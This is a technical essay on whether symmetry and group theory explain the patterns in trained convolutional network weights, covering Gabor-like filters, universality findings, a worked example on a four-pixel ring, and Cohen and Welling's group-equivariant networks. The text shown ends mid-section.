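# Does symmetry explain the weights of convolutional networks? Group-theoretic accounts and their evidence

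## The patterns in the weights, and the mathematics of symmetry

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mainly for images, that slides small grids of numbers over its input and records how well each grid matches at each place. Training starts with random values for these numbers, called weights, and adjusts them step by step until the network does its task well, such as naming the object in a photograph. Large networks have millions of weights, and networks trained separately differ in some respects, but researchers keep finding the same patterns in trained image networks. Several have proposed that these patterns come from symmetry. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when the cat is further to the left, and handling such shifts correctly restricts which weights a network can have.

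Group theory is the mathematics of symmetry. The accounts that use it concern different aspects of the weights, so we first describe what the weights are.

### Neurons, filters and convolutional layers

An artificial neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function $f$:

$$\text{output} = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

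A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Training changes the weights and the bias. A layer is a set of neurons that act on the same input, and a network is a stack of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input.

In a fully connected layer, every neuron has its own weight for every input number. A convolutional layer uses fewer weights because each neuron takes input only from a small patch, and neurons at different positions use the same weights. The small array of shared weights is called the filter, or kernel. *An Introduction to Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks for Continuous Groups* (Bekkers, 2021) describes the operation as template matching. The filter moves over the image, and at each position the layer multiplies filter and patch entry by entry and sums the products,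 so the score is high where the patch resembles the filter. The resulting grid of scores is a feature map. A layer with many filters produces a stack of feature maps, called its channels.

AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest in classifying photographs, shows how much weight sharing and small filters reduce the number of weights. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels and three colour channels deep, so each filter has 363 weights and the layer has about 35,000. The layer contains 290,400 neurons. If each neuron had its own 363 weights, the layer would need about 105 million. If each also took input from the whole image, it would need about 44 billion.

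### What turns up in trained networks

First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so one can print them as small colour pictures. Among AlexNet's 96, some show stripes at a particular angle and spacing, and others are soft blobs of colour. The striped ones resemble Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a wave that fades out away from a centre, or in symbols

$$g(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\phi\right),$$

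where $x'$ and $y'$ are the pixel coordinates after a rotation by the filter's preferred angle, $\lambda$ is the spacing of the stripes, $\phi$ their offset, $\sigma$ the size of the patch and $\gamma$ its elongation. Such a filter gives a strong response to an edge or a line at the right angle and a weak one to a uniform surface. The blobs often come as colour contrasts. *The Shape of Events* (2026) finds filters among the 64 in the first layer of ResNet-34, a later image network, that pass smoothly from one colour to its near complement.

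The first-layer filters of trained networks closely resemble Gabor functions, at least in favourable conditions. In *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs*, the best-fitting Gabor functions correlated with the first-layer filters of a trained network at 0.89 on average. That network had an extra filtering stage in front, which kept blob-like filters out of the layer under study. Without that stage, Gabor-like and blob-like filters mix in the same layer, so the figure somewhat overstates the fit for a more ordinary network.

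These filters appear with great regularity. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) remark that when training on natural images produces anything else, practitioners suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug. The same filters emerge, they note, from supervised classification and from training without labels. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches that oriented edge and blob detectors appear whatever the task.

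The receptive field of a visual neuron is the part of the scene, and the pattern of light and dark in it, to which the neuron responds. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) collects reports of Gabor-like receptive fields in the primary visual cortex of cats, monkeys and mice. Receptive fields are now measured with convolutional networks. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* describes fitting a network to each recorded neuron and a Gabor function to the filter that the network recovers. The Gabor analysis excludes neurons whose responses the networks predicted poorly, leaving 94 of 104 neurons in one visual area and 57 of 64 in another.

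Bekkers notes that the early layers of a network also often contain rotated copies of one kernel, such as edge detectors for different directions. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern beyond the first layer, in curve detectors that together cover all orientations.

### How alike separately trained networks are

Olah and colleagues gave the name universality to the idea that the same features form in different models and on different tasks. They had found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, which have rather different designs, but they called this evidence anecdotal. Others have measured how similar the features are across models.

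Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four AlexNet-type networks that differed only in their random starting weights and had nearly equal accuracy (58.65 to 58.84 per cent). For each channel in one network, they found the channel in another whose activity correlated best with it over the ImageNet validation images. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. On average, matched channels were most alike in the first layer and least alike in the fourth. The networks therefore shared a core set of features, but some features appeared in one network and not in another.

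Yosinski and colleagues tested how well learned features transfer to a new task. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two random halves, trained a network on one half, froze its first few layers, and trained new upper layers on the other half. The first two layers transferred with almost no loss of accuracy. Including the third caused a slight loss, and including layers four to seven caused a larger one. In a control experiment, they reused the frozen layers on their original classes, and accuracy still fell when the split came in the middle layers. Part of the loss therefore arises because neurons in neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and retraining only the upper layers did not recover that adaptation. The rest reflects features specific to the original classes.

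Activity and usefulness are indirect evidence about weights, since two networks can compute similar things in different ways. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, therefore compared the weights themselves. For each layer of a VGG network, a plain stack of convolutions, they pooled all the filters and computed the patterns along which these vary most (the eigenvectors of their covariance). From the second layer onwards, the same small set of patterns appeared at every depth, with filters 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide, and on three image collections. It appeared even when the training images had random labels, which leave the network nothing sensible to learn about objects. The first layer had a different set.

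*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) builds on a similar finding for another type of network, in which each filter handles a single channel. Automatic clustering sorted millions of these filters, from all layers, into a few classes that look like smooth bumps (Gaussians) and their derivatives.

Guth and Ménard found a different pattern in the weights that mix channels. These were strongly similar across networks trained on different natural images, but less so towards the output, and training on random labels led to largely different weights.

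In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) tested whether groups of neurons in two networks with the same architecture span the same space of activity, which can happen even when no single neuron has a counterpart in the other network. They found convolutional layers less alike than people had assumed. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, an overview of the field, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) see a general trend towards similarity but stress that its extent depends heavily on the measure of comparison, and that the match with brains remains controversial. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) covers 162 models and finds that some dimensions of object similarity recur across models and others do not, with the recurring ones easier to interpret. Models richer in recurring dimensions also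 better predict activity in the part of the macaque brain that handles object recognition. These findings concern what networks compute about whole objects, however, which is far removed from the shape of first-layer filters.

Universality is thus well established for the first layer and for the spatial patterns inside filters, but less consistent for the rest. It also doesn't explain why networks converge on similar patterns. Symmetry is one possible cause, but so are training on the same photographs and using the same training method.

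### Three meanings of "the form of the weights"

An explanation of "the form of the weights" can be about three separate things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

A *sharing pattern* determines which weights of a layer must be equal. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position. Engineers build this pattern in before training starts, so it is not a result of training.

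A *filter family* is a set of learned filters that are rotated, mirrored or rescaled copies of one another, such as edge detectors at a dozen angles. The design of an ordinary network does not make any filter a copy of another, so any filter families in it come from training.

The *filter shape* is the actual pattern of values inside one filter, for example Gabor-like stripes instead of a checkerboard or noise.

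Most disagreements about symmetry and weights become clearer once one asks whether an argument is about the sharing pattern or the values in the filter. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, widen the sharing pattern so that each filter comes with its rotated and mirrored copies by construction. Kondor and Trivedi (2018) prove that a network which respects a symmetry must have a sharing pattern of the convolutional kind. Neither result determines the values in the filter that gets copied, and no theorem about sharing patterns alone would explain the Gabor filters. Marchetti and colleagues make a claim about filter shape, as does the rival account, which derives the shapes from the statistics of natural images.

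### A strong claim and a weak one

Guth and Ménard summarise the symmetry proposals cautiously, saying that symmetry groups of the data may determine "certain aspects" of the weights. There are both stronger and weaker versions of this claim.

The strong claim is that the symmetries of the data determine the weights, so anyone who knows the symmetry group could write down in advance what the network will learn. Sophia Sanborn, who co-wrote *Harmonics of Learning*, argued for this view in a workshop talk, *Symmetry and Universality*. The talk presents convergent learning as "a byproduct of the symmetries of natural data" and offers a proof that certain features must emerge in networks whose task requires invariance.

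On the weak claim, symmetries only restrict the weights. Bekkers gives a small example. A layer that maps a signal with $N$ samples on a circle to $N$ outputs generally needs an $N \times N$ table of weights. If shifting the input must shift the output by the same amount, every row of the table is a shifted copy of the first, which leaves $N$ free weights instead of $N^2$. Those $N$ weights can still take any values, so something else, such as the task or the images, has to determine them.

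The strong claim also depends on more steps, any of which could fail. A symmetry of the data is a transformation that preserves either the distribution of inputs (shifted photographs are as common as unshifted ones) or the correct answer for each input (a shifted cat is still a cat). Cohen and Welling observe that for most perception tasks both hold approximately for shifts. But a network trained on symmetric data may not be symmetric itself, and a symmetric network need not have weights of one particular shape. The theorem of Marchetti and colleagues covers the step from an invariant network to its weights, under certain conditions. It does not address whether training produces an invariant network.

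### A ring of four pixels

All the definitions that these arguments need fit on a very small image. Take four pixels, numbered 0 to 3, and arrange them in a circle, so that pixel 0 comes after pixel 3. An image is four numbers, $x=(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3)$. Let $s$ be the shift that moves everything one pixel along:

$$s\cdot x = (x_3,x_0,x_1,x_2).$$

Shifting twice gives $s^2$, shifting three times gives $s^3$, and a fourth shift brings the image back to where it started. There are four transformations: $s$, $s^2$, $s^3$ and $e$, which leaves the image where it is.

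These transformations form a group, meaning a set of transformations that we can compose and undo. The product of any two elements is also in the set, how a longer product is grouped does not change the result, one element leaves everything unchanged, and every element has an inverse. On the ring, $s^2$ followed by $s^3$ equals $s$, and $s^3$ undoes $s$.

A group action is a rule for how the elements of a group transform some kind of object, where acting with $h$ and then with $g$ is the same as acting once with the product $gh$. The same group can act on several kinds of object. For example, $s$ sends pixel $j$ to pixel $j+1$, moves the four values of an image as above, and leaves a label such as "cat" unchanged.

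A function $f$ of the image is invariant if its output stays the same when the image shifts, $f(g\cdot x)=f(x)$ for each of the four shifts $g$. Total brightness, $x_0+x_1+x_2+x_3$, is an example. The function is equivariant if its output changes by a corresponding transformation, $f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$. The position of the brightest pixel is equivariant, since it shifts with the image. This example also separates the two senses of data symmetry, because shifted images may be equally common even though the correct answer changes. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the group does nothing to the output. Cohen and Welling prefer general equivariance inside a network, because invariant features lack the position information needed to check whether an eye is in the right place relative to a nose.

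### Convolution and pooling on the ring

A convolutional layer on the ring has a filter $w=(w_0,w_1,w_2,w_3)$ and computes

$$y_i=\sum_j w_{j-i}\,x_j,$$

where the indices wrap around, so that $w_{-1}$ means $w_3$. As a table with one row for each output pixel, the weights are:

| Output | Weight on $x_0$ | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Weight on $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_0$ | $w_0$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
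| $y_1$ | $w_3$ | $w_0$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
| $y_2$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_0$ | $w_1$ |
| $y_3$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_0$ |

Sixteen entries, four free weights: the table displays the sharing pattern. (Strictly this formula is a correlation, since a convolution in the mathematical sense flips the filter first. Deep-learning authors use one word for both, and because training sets the filter anyway the difference has no consequences here.)

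To see that the layer is equivariant, feed it the shifted image, whose value at pixel $j$ is $x_{j-1}$, and rename the summation index $k=j-1$:

$$\sum_j w_{j-i}\,x_{j-1}=\sum_k w_{k-(i-1)}\,x_k = y_{i-1}.$$

The new output at pixel $i$ is the old output at pixel $i-1$, so the output has shifted by one pixel. This holds for any $w$. Cohen and Welling give the same calculation for images on an infinite grid. Real photographs have borders, so the property holds except for effects at the edges.

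For example, the weights $w=(1,-1,0,0)$ subtract from each pixel its next neighbour. They turn the image $(5,1,0,0)$ into $(4,1,0,-5)$ and the shifted image $(0,5,1,0)$ into $(-5,4,1,0)$, which is the same four numbers shifted by one place.

The ReLU treats each pixel separately, so it preserves equivariance, and the two outputs become $(4,1,0,0)$ and $(0,4,1,0)$. Pooling then combines values from several positions. Over the whole ring, max pooling gives 4 for both images, and sum pooling gives 5 for both. Shifting the input only moves an equivariant layer's values around, and a maximum or a sum doesn't depend on where the values are, so the pooled output is invariant. Without the ReLU, the sum over all positions would always equal $(w_0+w_1+w_2+w_3)(x_0+x_1+x_2+x_3)$, so it would depend on the image only through its total brightness.

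Most networks pool over small windows and keep only some of the results. AlexNet takes the maximum over windows of 3 by 3 and moves the window two pixels at a time. This makes the network slightly more tolerant of small shifts, but its equivariance becomes less exact. On the ring, suppose a layer takes the maximum over each pixel and its next neighbour and keeps only the results at pixels 0 and 2. The map $(4,1,0,0)$ becomes $(4,0)$. Its shift by one, $(0,4,1,0)$, becomes $(4,1)$, which is not a rearrangement of $(4,0)$. Its shift by two, $(0,0,4,1)$, becomes $(0,4)$, which is $(4,0)$ shifted by one. Only the shifts by zero and two remain symmetries of the layer. Cohen and Welling state the general rule that after subsampling, a layer is equivariant to a subgroup rather than the whole group.

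### The harmonics of the ring

A representation of a group is a way for it to act on lists of numbers through matrices. On four-pixel images, $s$ is a four-by-four matrix that shifts the entries along. This representation splits into smaller ones. For example, an image with the same value everywhere, $(a,a,a,a)$, is unchanged by every shift, so the uniform images form a one-dimensional space that the group maps to itself. A representation is irreducible, or an irrep, if it contains no smaller nonzero space that the group maps to itself. A group's representations are built from irreps.

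Marchetti and colleagues recall the standard fact that when the order of composition never matters in a group, as with shifts, every irrep over the complex numbers is one-dimensional. A one-dimensional irrep represents each shift by a single number, so there must be patterns on the ring, called harmonics, that a shift only multiplies by a number. For a ring of $d$ pixels, the harmonics are the waves $h_k(j)=e^{2\pi i kj/d}$, where $i$ is now the square root of $-1$ and $k$, which runs from 0 to $d-1$, counts how many times the wave goes round. For $d=4$, this is $h_k(j)=i^{kj}$.

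| $k$ | Harmonic at pixels 0, 1, 2, 3 | The same after one shift | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1,\,1,\,1,\,1)$ | $(1,\,1,\,1,\,1)$ | $1$ |
| 1 | $(1,\,i,\,-1,\,-i)$ | $(-i,\,1,\,i,\,-1)$ | $-i$ |
| 2 | $(1,\,-1,\,1,\,-1)$ | $(-1,\,1,\,-1,\,1)$ | $-1$ |
| 3 | $(1,\,-i,\,-1,\,i)$ | $(i,\,1,\,-i,\,-1)$ | $i$ |

The reason is one line long. After a shift the value at pixel $j$ is $h_k(j-1)=i^{k(j-1)}=i^{-k}\,h_k(j)$, and $i^{-k}$ does not depend on $j$.

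The four harmonics are at right angles to each other, and every image on the ring is a weighted sum of them. The Fourier transform computes each coefficient in that sum by multiplying the image by the complex conjugate of the harmonic and adding up the results. For $(5,1,0,0)$ and $k=1$ this gives $5-i$. For the shifted image it gives $-1-5i$, which is $5-i$ times $-i$, as expected from the table. The squared size of both numbers is 26. A neuron whose weights are a harmonic, followed by a function that keeps only the size of the result, is therefore invariant to shifts without any pooling over positions. Marchetti and colleagues argue in the opposite direction, from invariance to harmonics, which is much harder.

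Most networks have real weights, so a complex harmonic appears as a pair of real patterns, its real and imaginary parts. For $h_1$ these are a cosine, $(1,0,-1,0)$, and a sine, $(0,1,0,-1)$. A shift turns the cosine into the sine and the sine into minus the cosine. The sum of the two squared responses to $(5,1,0,0)$ is again $25+1=26$.

Every entry of a harmonic has magnitude one, so a harmonic covers the whole ring evenly, whereas a Gabor filter is localised, fading away from its centre. An argument that derives harmonics from symmetry must also explain this localisation to account for the filters of AlexNet.

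### Adding reflections

The ring can also be flipped over. The reflection $r$ sends pixel $j$ to pixel $-j$, so it swaps pixels 1 and 3 and leaves 0 and 2 in place. Together with the shifts, it generates a group of eight elements, the symmetry group of a square. The order of operations matters in this group, because shifting by one and then reflecting sends pixel 0 to 3, but reflecting first sends it to 1.

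An ordinary convolutional layer is in general not equivariant to the flip. The filter $(1,-1,0,0)$ turns the mirrored image $(5,0,0,1)$ into $(5,0,-1,-4)$, but equivariance would require the mirrored version of the earlier output, $(4,-5,0,1)$. The mirrored filter $(1,0,0,-1)$ does produce $(4,-5,0,1)$ from the mirrored image. A layer that contains both filters is therefore equivariant as a whole, because flipping the image flips the two feature maps and swaps them. Cohen and Welling make the same point about rotations, noting that if an ordinary network happens to learn rotated copies of a filter, the stack of its feature maps is equivariant even though no single map is. This kind of equivariance appears in the weights as filter families.

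The irreps change as well. A reflection leaves $h_0$ and $h_2$ alone and exchanges $h_1$ with $h_3$. Neither $h_1$ nor $h_3$ now spans a space of its own, since the flip carries one into the other. The plane that they span together is irreducible: the only lines in it that the shift preserves are those of $h_1$ and $h_3$, and the reflection preserves neither. On this plane, with $h_1$ and $h_3$ as axes, the group acts through two-by-two matrices,

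$$s \mapsto \begin{pmatrix}-i&0\\0&i\end{pmatrix},\qquad r\mapsto\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the harmonic that belongs to this irrep takes matrices as its values in place of single numbers. This is typical of groups in which order matters, and it is why Marchetti and colleagues need neurons with matrix-valued signals for the general case.

The squares of the dimensions of a group's irreps add up to the number of elements in the group. For the four shifts, the sum is $1+1+1+1=4$. For the eight shifts and reflections, it is $1+1+1+1+4=8$, from four one-dimensional irreps and one two-dimensional irrep. Images on the ring contain only three of these five irreps, namely $h_0$, $h_2$ and the plane of $h_1$ and $h_3$, whose dimensions add up to four, the number of pixels. The other two appear only in signals with one value for each of the eight group elements instead of one for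 each pixel.

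## Cohen and Welling: building rotations and reflections into the weights

On the ring of four pixels, a layer that contains a filter together with its mirror image is equivariant to reflections as well as shifts. Cohen and Welling made this a rule for designing networks. For some images, such as tissue under a microscope, rotating or shifting the image doesn't change its label, so a layer should reuse each filter in every orientation as well as at every position. An ordinary network has to learn a separate edge detector, with its own weights, for each angle. A G-CNN learns the weights of one filter, and the rotated copies are built into its design.

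### The groups p4 and p4m

Cohen and Welling built G-CNNs for two groups. The group p4 consists of all combinations of whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns. Three integers specify an element, namely the number of quarter turns $r$ (0 to 3) and the shift $(u,v)$, and they fit into a matrix:

$$g(r,u,v)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos(r\pi/2)&-\sin(r\pi/2)&u\\ \sin(r\pi/2)&\cos(r\pi/2)&v\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

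The matrix acts on a pixel $(a,b)$ written as the column $(a,b,1)$. For example, $g(1,2,0)$ is a quarter turn followed by a shift of two pixels to the right. It takes the pixel $(1,0)$ first to $(0,1)$ and then to $(2,1)$. Multiplying two matrices composes their transformations.

The group p4m adds reflections. Its matrices have a fourth integer $m$, which is 0 or 1, and a factor $(-1)^m$ on the first two entries of the top row. p4 contains four transformations that keep a given pixel fixed, and p4m contains eight, which are the symmetries of a square. Both groups rotate only by multiples of 90 degrees because no other rotation maps a square grid of pixels exactly onto itself.

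### From the image to a function on the group

The layer on the ring computed $y_i=\sum_j w_{j-i}\,x_j$. The index $j-i$ is where pixel $j$ ends up once we undo the shift by $i$. The first layer of a G-CNN does the same with any transformation $g$ in the group:

$$y(g)=\sum_{p} x(p)\,w(g^{-1}p),$$

where $x(p)$ is the value of the image at pixel $p$ and $w$ is the filter. (With several colour channels, the layer sums over those as well.) If the group contains only shifts, this is ordinary convolution. With p4, the output has a value for every position and every orientation, so one filter produces four feature maps. With p4m it produces eight.

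Take a filter that responds to a vertical edge with its bright side on the right. The layer applies four versions of it, each a quarter turn anticlockwise from the one before:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\;
\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&0&0\\-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\;
\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix},\;
\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\0&0&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

These matrices have 36 entries but only nine free weights. On an image patch with 2s in the right column and 0s elsewhere, the four filters give the responses $(6,0,-6,0)$. A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the 2s to the top row and changes the responses to $(0,6,0,-6)$. The numbers have moved along by one place, just as a shift moved the outputs along the ring. So when the whole image makes this turn, each of the four feature maps turns with it and takes the place of the map for the next orientation.

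Under p4m the same filter has eight versions, but only four differ because it looks the same upside down. A filter with no rotation or reflection symmetry would have eight different versions.

### From group to group

The second layer receives a function on the group, so its filter must also be a function on the group:

$$y(g)=\sum_{h\in G} x(h)\,w(g^{-1}h).$$

For p4, such a filter has four patches of weights, one for each orientation map of the layer below. To rotate the filter by 90 degrees, the layer rotates each patch by 90 degrees and moves it to the next orientation.

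This lets a G-CNN reuse combinations of features. Suppose a filter has a weight of 1 on the "bright side right" map, one pixel above the centre, and another on the "bright side up" map, one pixel to the right. It responds to the corner of a bright region that extends up and to the right. The rotated copy has its weights on "bright side up", one pixel to the left, and on "bright side left", one pixel above, so it detects the corner of a region that extends up and to the left. Training has to find only one of the four corner detectors.

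The proof of equivariance follows the one for the ring. If a transformation $u$ acts on the input, the value at $h$ becomes $x(u^{-1}h)$. As $h$ runs through the whole group, so does $uh$, and we can rename the summation index:

$$\sum_{h} x(u^{-1}h)\,w(g^{-1}h)=\sum_{h}x(h)\,w(g^{-1}uh)=\sum_h x(h)\,w\big((u^{-1}g)^{-1}h\big)=y(u^{-1}g).$$

When the input is transformed, the output is transformed in the same way, whatever the values of $w$. The ReLU preserves this property, as it did on the ring. To make the final result invariant, the pooling near the end of the network must now cover all orientations as well as all positions.

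Suppose a p4 layer has 10 input and 10 output channels, each a set of four maps, and uses 3 by 3 patches. It has $10\times10\times4\times9=3{,}600$ free weights and produces 40 maps. An ordinary layer that turns 40 maps into 40 needs $40\times40\times9=14{,}400$ weights. With 3,600, it could turn only 20 maps into 20. The G-CNN layer needs fewer weights than an ordinary layer with the same number of maps, but no less arithmetic, because it still convolves its input with all the rotated filters. At equal numbers of weights, a p4 layer therefore does about four times the arithmetic of an ordinary one, and a p4m layer about eight times.

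### Rotated digits and small photographs

Cohen and Welling first tested the design on rotated MNIST, a collection of 62,000 handwritten digits turned to random angles. They trained on 10,000 of them and tested on 50,000. Their baseline, an ordinary seven-layer network with 20 channels per layer, misclassified 5.03 per cent of the test digits. Replacing its convolutions with p4 convolutions, at roughly the same number of weights, cut the error to 2.28 per cent. The best earlier result was 3.98 per cent. A variant that took the maximum over orientations after every layer had an error of 3.21 per cent, worse than the full G-CNN because it discarded the relative orientation of features too early.

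CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Cohen and Welling changed the convolutions in two existing architectures and reduced the number of filters to keep the number of weights about the same. They trained each network both on the plain images and on images with random flips and small shifts (data augmentation).

| Network | Convolution | Error, plain images (%) | Error, augmented images (%) | Weights (millions) |
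|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN | ordinary | 9.44 | 8.86 | 1.37 |
| All-CNN | p4 | 8.84 | 7.67 | 1.37 |
| All-CNN | p4m | 7.59 | 7.04 | 1.22 |
| ResNet44 | ordinary | 9.45 | 5.61 | 2.64 |
| ResNet44 | p4m | 6.46 | 4.94 | 2.62 |

A wider 26-layer network with p4m convolutions, trained with data augmentation, reached an error rate of 4.19 per cent, close to the 4.17 per cent of a published network with five times as many weights.

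The G-CNNs did better than their baselines on CIFAR-10, even though objects in these photographs usually stand upright and rotation is therefore not a symmetry of the images. Cohen and Welling concluded that the method can help even when the symmetry is incomplete. One possible reason is that edges and corners occur at all angles even where whole objects don't. Another is that the p4m networks had more feature maps and did more arithmetic than their baselines. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

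### Steerable filters

Turning a filter by 30 degrees moves its weights to places between the pixels, and estimating the values there causes errors, which are severe for small filters. Weiler, Hamprecht and Storath (2017), in *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs*, avoided the problem with steerable filters. A filter is steerable if each of its rotated copies is a weighted sum of a few fixed filters. They used circular harmonics, which are waves that run around a centre:

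$$\psi_k(\rho,\varphi)=\tau(\rho)\,e^{ik\varphi}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance from the centre, $\varphi$ the angle, $k$ the number of waves in a full circle, and $\tau$ any function of the distance. Rotating this pattern by an angle $\theta$ multiplies it by $e^{-ik\theta}$, just as a shift multiplied the harmonics of the ring by a number. For $k=1$, the real part shows how steering works:

$$\tau(\rho)\cos(\varphi-\theta)=\cos\theta\cdot\tau(\rho)\cos\varphi+\sin\theta\cdot\tau(\rho)\sin\varphi.$$

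The two fixed filters on the right are a horizontal and a vertical edge detector, and a weighted sum of them gives an edge detector at any angle. Weiler and his co-authors built every filter as a sum of such harmonics with trainable coefficients. To rotate a filter by $\theta$, the network only multiplies the coefficients by the factors $e^{-ik\theta}$.

On rotated MNIST, accuracy improved with the number of orientations up to about 12 to 16. In almost all cases, going from two orientations to four helped more than doubling the training data did. With 16 orientations the error was 0.88 per cent, and it fell to 0.71 per cent when the training digits were randomly rotated.

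In *Steerable CNNs*, Cohen and Welling (2016) used irreps to design the feature maps themselves. Under the eight symmetries of the square, the nine-dimensional space of 3 by 3 filters splits into three patterns that never change (the centre, the four sides and the four corners), two that change sign after a quarter turn, and two pairs whose members mix with each other, as the sine and cosine did on the ring. If a layer must turn an image into a single map that simply rotates or flips along with the image, its filter can contain only the three unchanging patterns, which leaves three free weights instead of nine. Requiring each map to transform this way on its own therefore restricts the shape of a filter, whereas a G-CNN places the requirement only on the whole set of rotated copies, and each filter keeps all nine weights.

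### Does built-in symmetry still pay?

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small, and many researchers now doubt that building in symmetry is worthwhile when data and computing power are plentiful. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, links this doubt to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the view that general-purpose methods that scale eventually beat methods with built-in human knowledge. A network can instead learn a symmetry from augmented data, as AlphaFold 3, a prominent 2024 model of protein structure, does.

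In theory, invariance to a group reduces the number of examples a network needs by about the size of the group, since all transformed copies of an example count as one. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) points out that experiments often don't separate the benefit of the correct symmetry from the benefit of any constraint of similar strength. It proposes testing an equivariant model against four controls on a task with a known group.

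Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, separated the effects of data and computing power. They trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to predict the motion of colliding objects, a task with an exact symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts in space. With little data, the equivariant transformer did far better than an ordinary one, but augmentation closed this gap when training ran through the data thousands of times. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant model had about half the loss of the ordinary one at every budget from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. These operation counts are idealised, and two runs with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time.

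Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained models on 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The more fully a model carried rotational symmetry through its layers, the faster its error fell with additional computing, measured in either operations or processor hours. An ordinary model trained with a loss function that rewards symmetric predictions did not gain the same benefit. Ali, Liò and Vicary (2025), in *Parameter-free approximate equivariance for tasks with finite group symmetry*, had more success with a similar loss function. On three benchmarks, their method often equalled or beat equivariant architectures while using a fraction of the weights.

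Photographs lack the exact symmetries of the physical tasks. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compares ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a version that has quarter turns built in. Building in the turns raised accuracy on photographs of cat and dog breeds from 56.1 to 71.4 per cent, but only from 83.2 to 85.0 per cent on microscope images of tissue, where orientation has no meaning. Training the ordinary network on rotated copies instead lowered its accuracy on both, to 47.0 per cent on the pets. Since the gain was larger on the pets, which appear upright, the benefit cannot depend on the whole image having the symmetry.

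Adding rotated images to the training data also did not close the gap in most of the comparisons in *GC-LIF* (2026), which tests networks on rotated versions of small images. A group-convolutional network trained without rotated images outperformed an ordinary network trained with them on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (Japanese characters) and CIFAR-10.

Symmetry can also reduce computation at a larger scale. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) built quarter turns and reflections into vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. It treated each set of eight features as a function on the eight-element symmetry group and wrote that function in terms of the group's harmonics. A general linear map from eight numbers to eight takes 64 multiplications. An equivariant map can mix only copies of the same irrep, so it takes one multiplication for each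 of the four one-dimensional irreps and eight for the two copies of the two-dimensional one, which makes 12 in total, or 5.33 times fewer. With ordinary layers at the end, the largest models needed 40 per cent fewer operations than the standard version and matched its accuracy on ImageNet-1K. The old objection that equivariant image networks need more computation therefore no longer holds, at least up to the scale of ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs.

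### What the argument says about learned weights

Cohen and Welling proposed a way to design networks and did not claim that an ordinary network would learn the same weights. To support equivariance as a design principle, they cited Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), whose *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* measured how AlexNet's features respond to flips, rescaling and rotation. The design does not determine the shape of the filters. A G-CNN with random weights is as equivariant as a trained one, because it uses rotated copies of every filter, whether that filter is noise or an edge detector.

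A model from five years earlier shows where a filter's shape can come from. Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011), in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, started from sparse coding, a method that learns a dictionary of patterns such that a few of them add up to any given image. On photographs, most of the learned patterns are edge detectors that repeat at many positions, sizes and angles. They therefore let training find a single pattern and generated the rest of the dictionary by shifting, rotating and rescaling it. From a random start, this pattern became a Gabor-like edge. The model needed about half as many active patterns as an ordinary dictionary to reconstruct new images equally well, and 100 training images were enough to learn the edge. The hand-chosen transformations account for the family of filters, while the edge shape came from the photographs and the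 sparsity requirement.

Two papers that Cohen and Welling wrote before the G-CNN come closer to deriving the shape from symmetry itself. In the model of Cohen and Welling (2014), in *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups*, an image patch $x$ and its transformed version $y$ satisfy

$$y=W\,R\,W^{T}x+\text{noise}.$$

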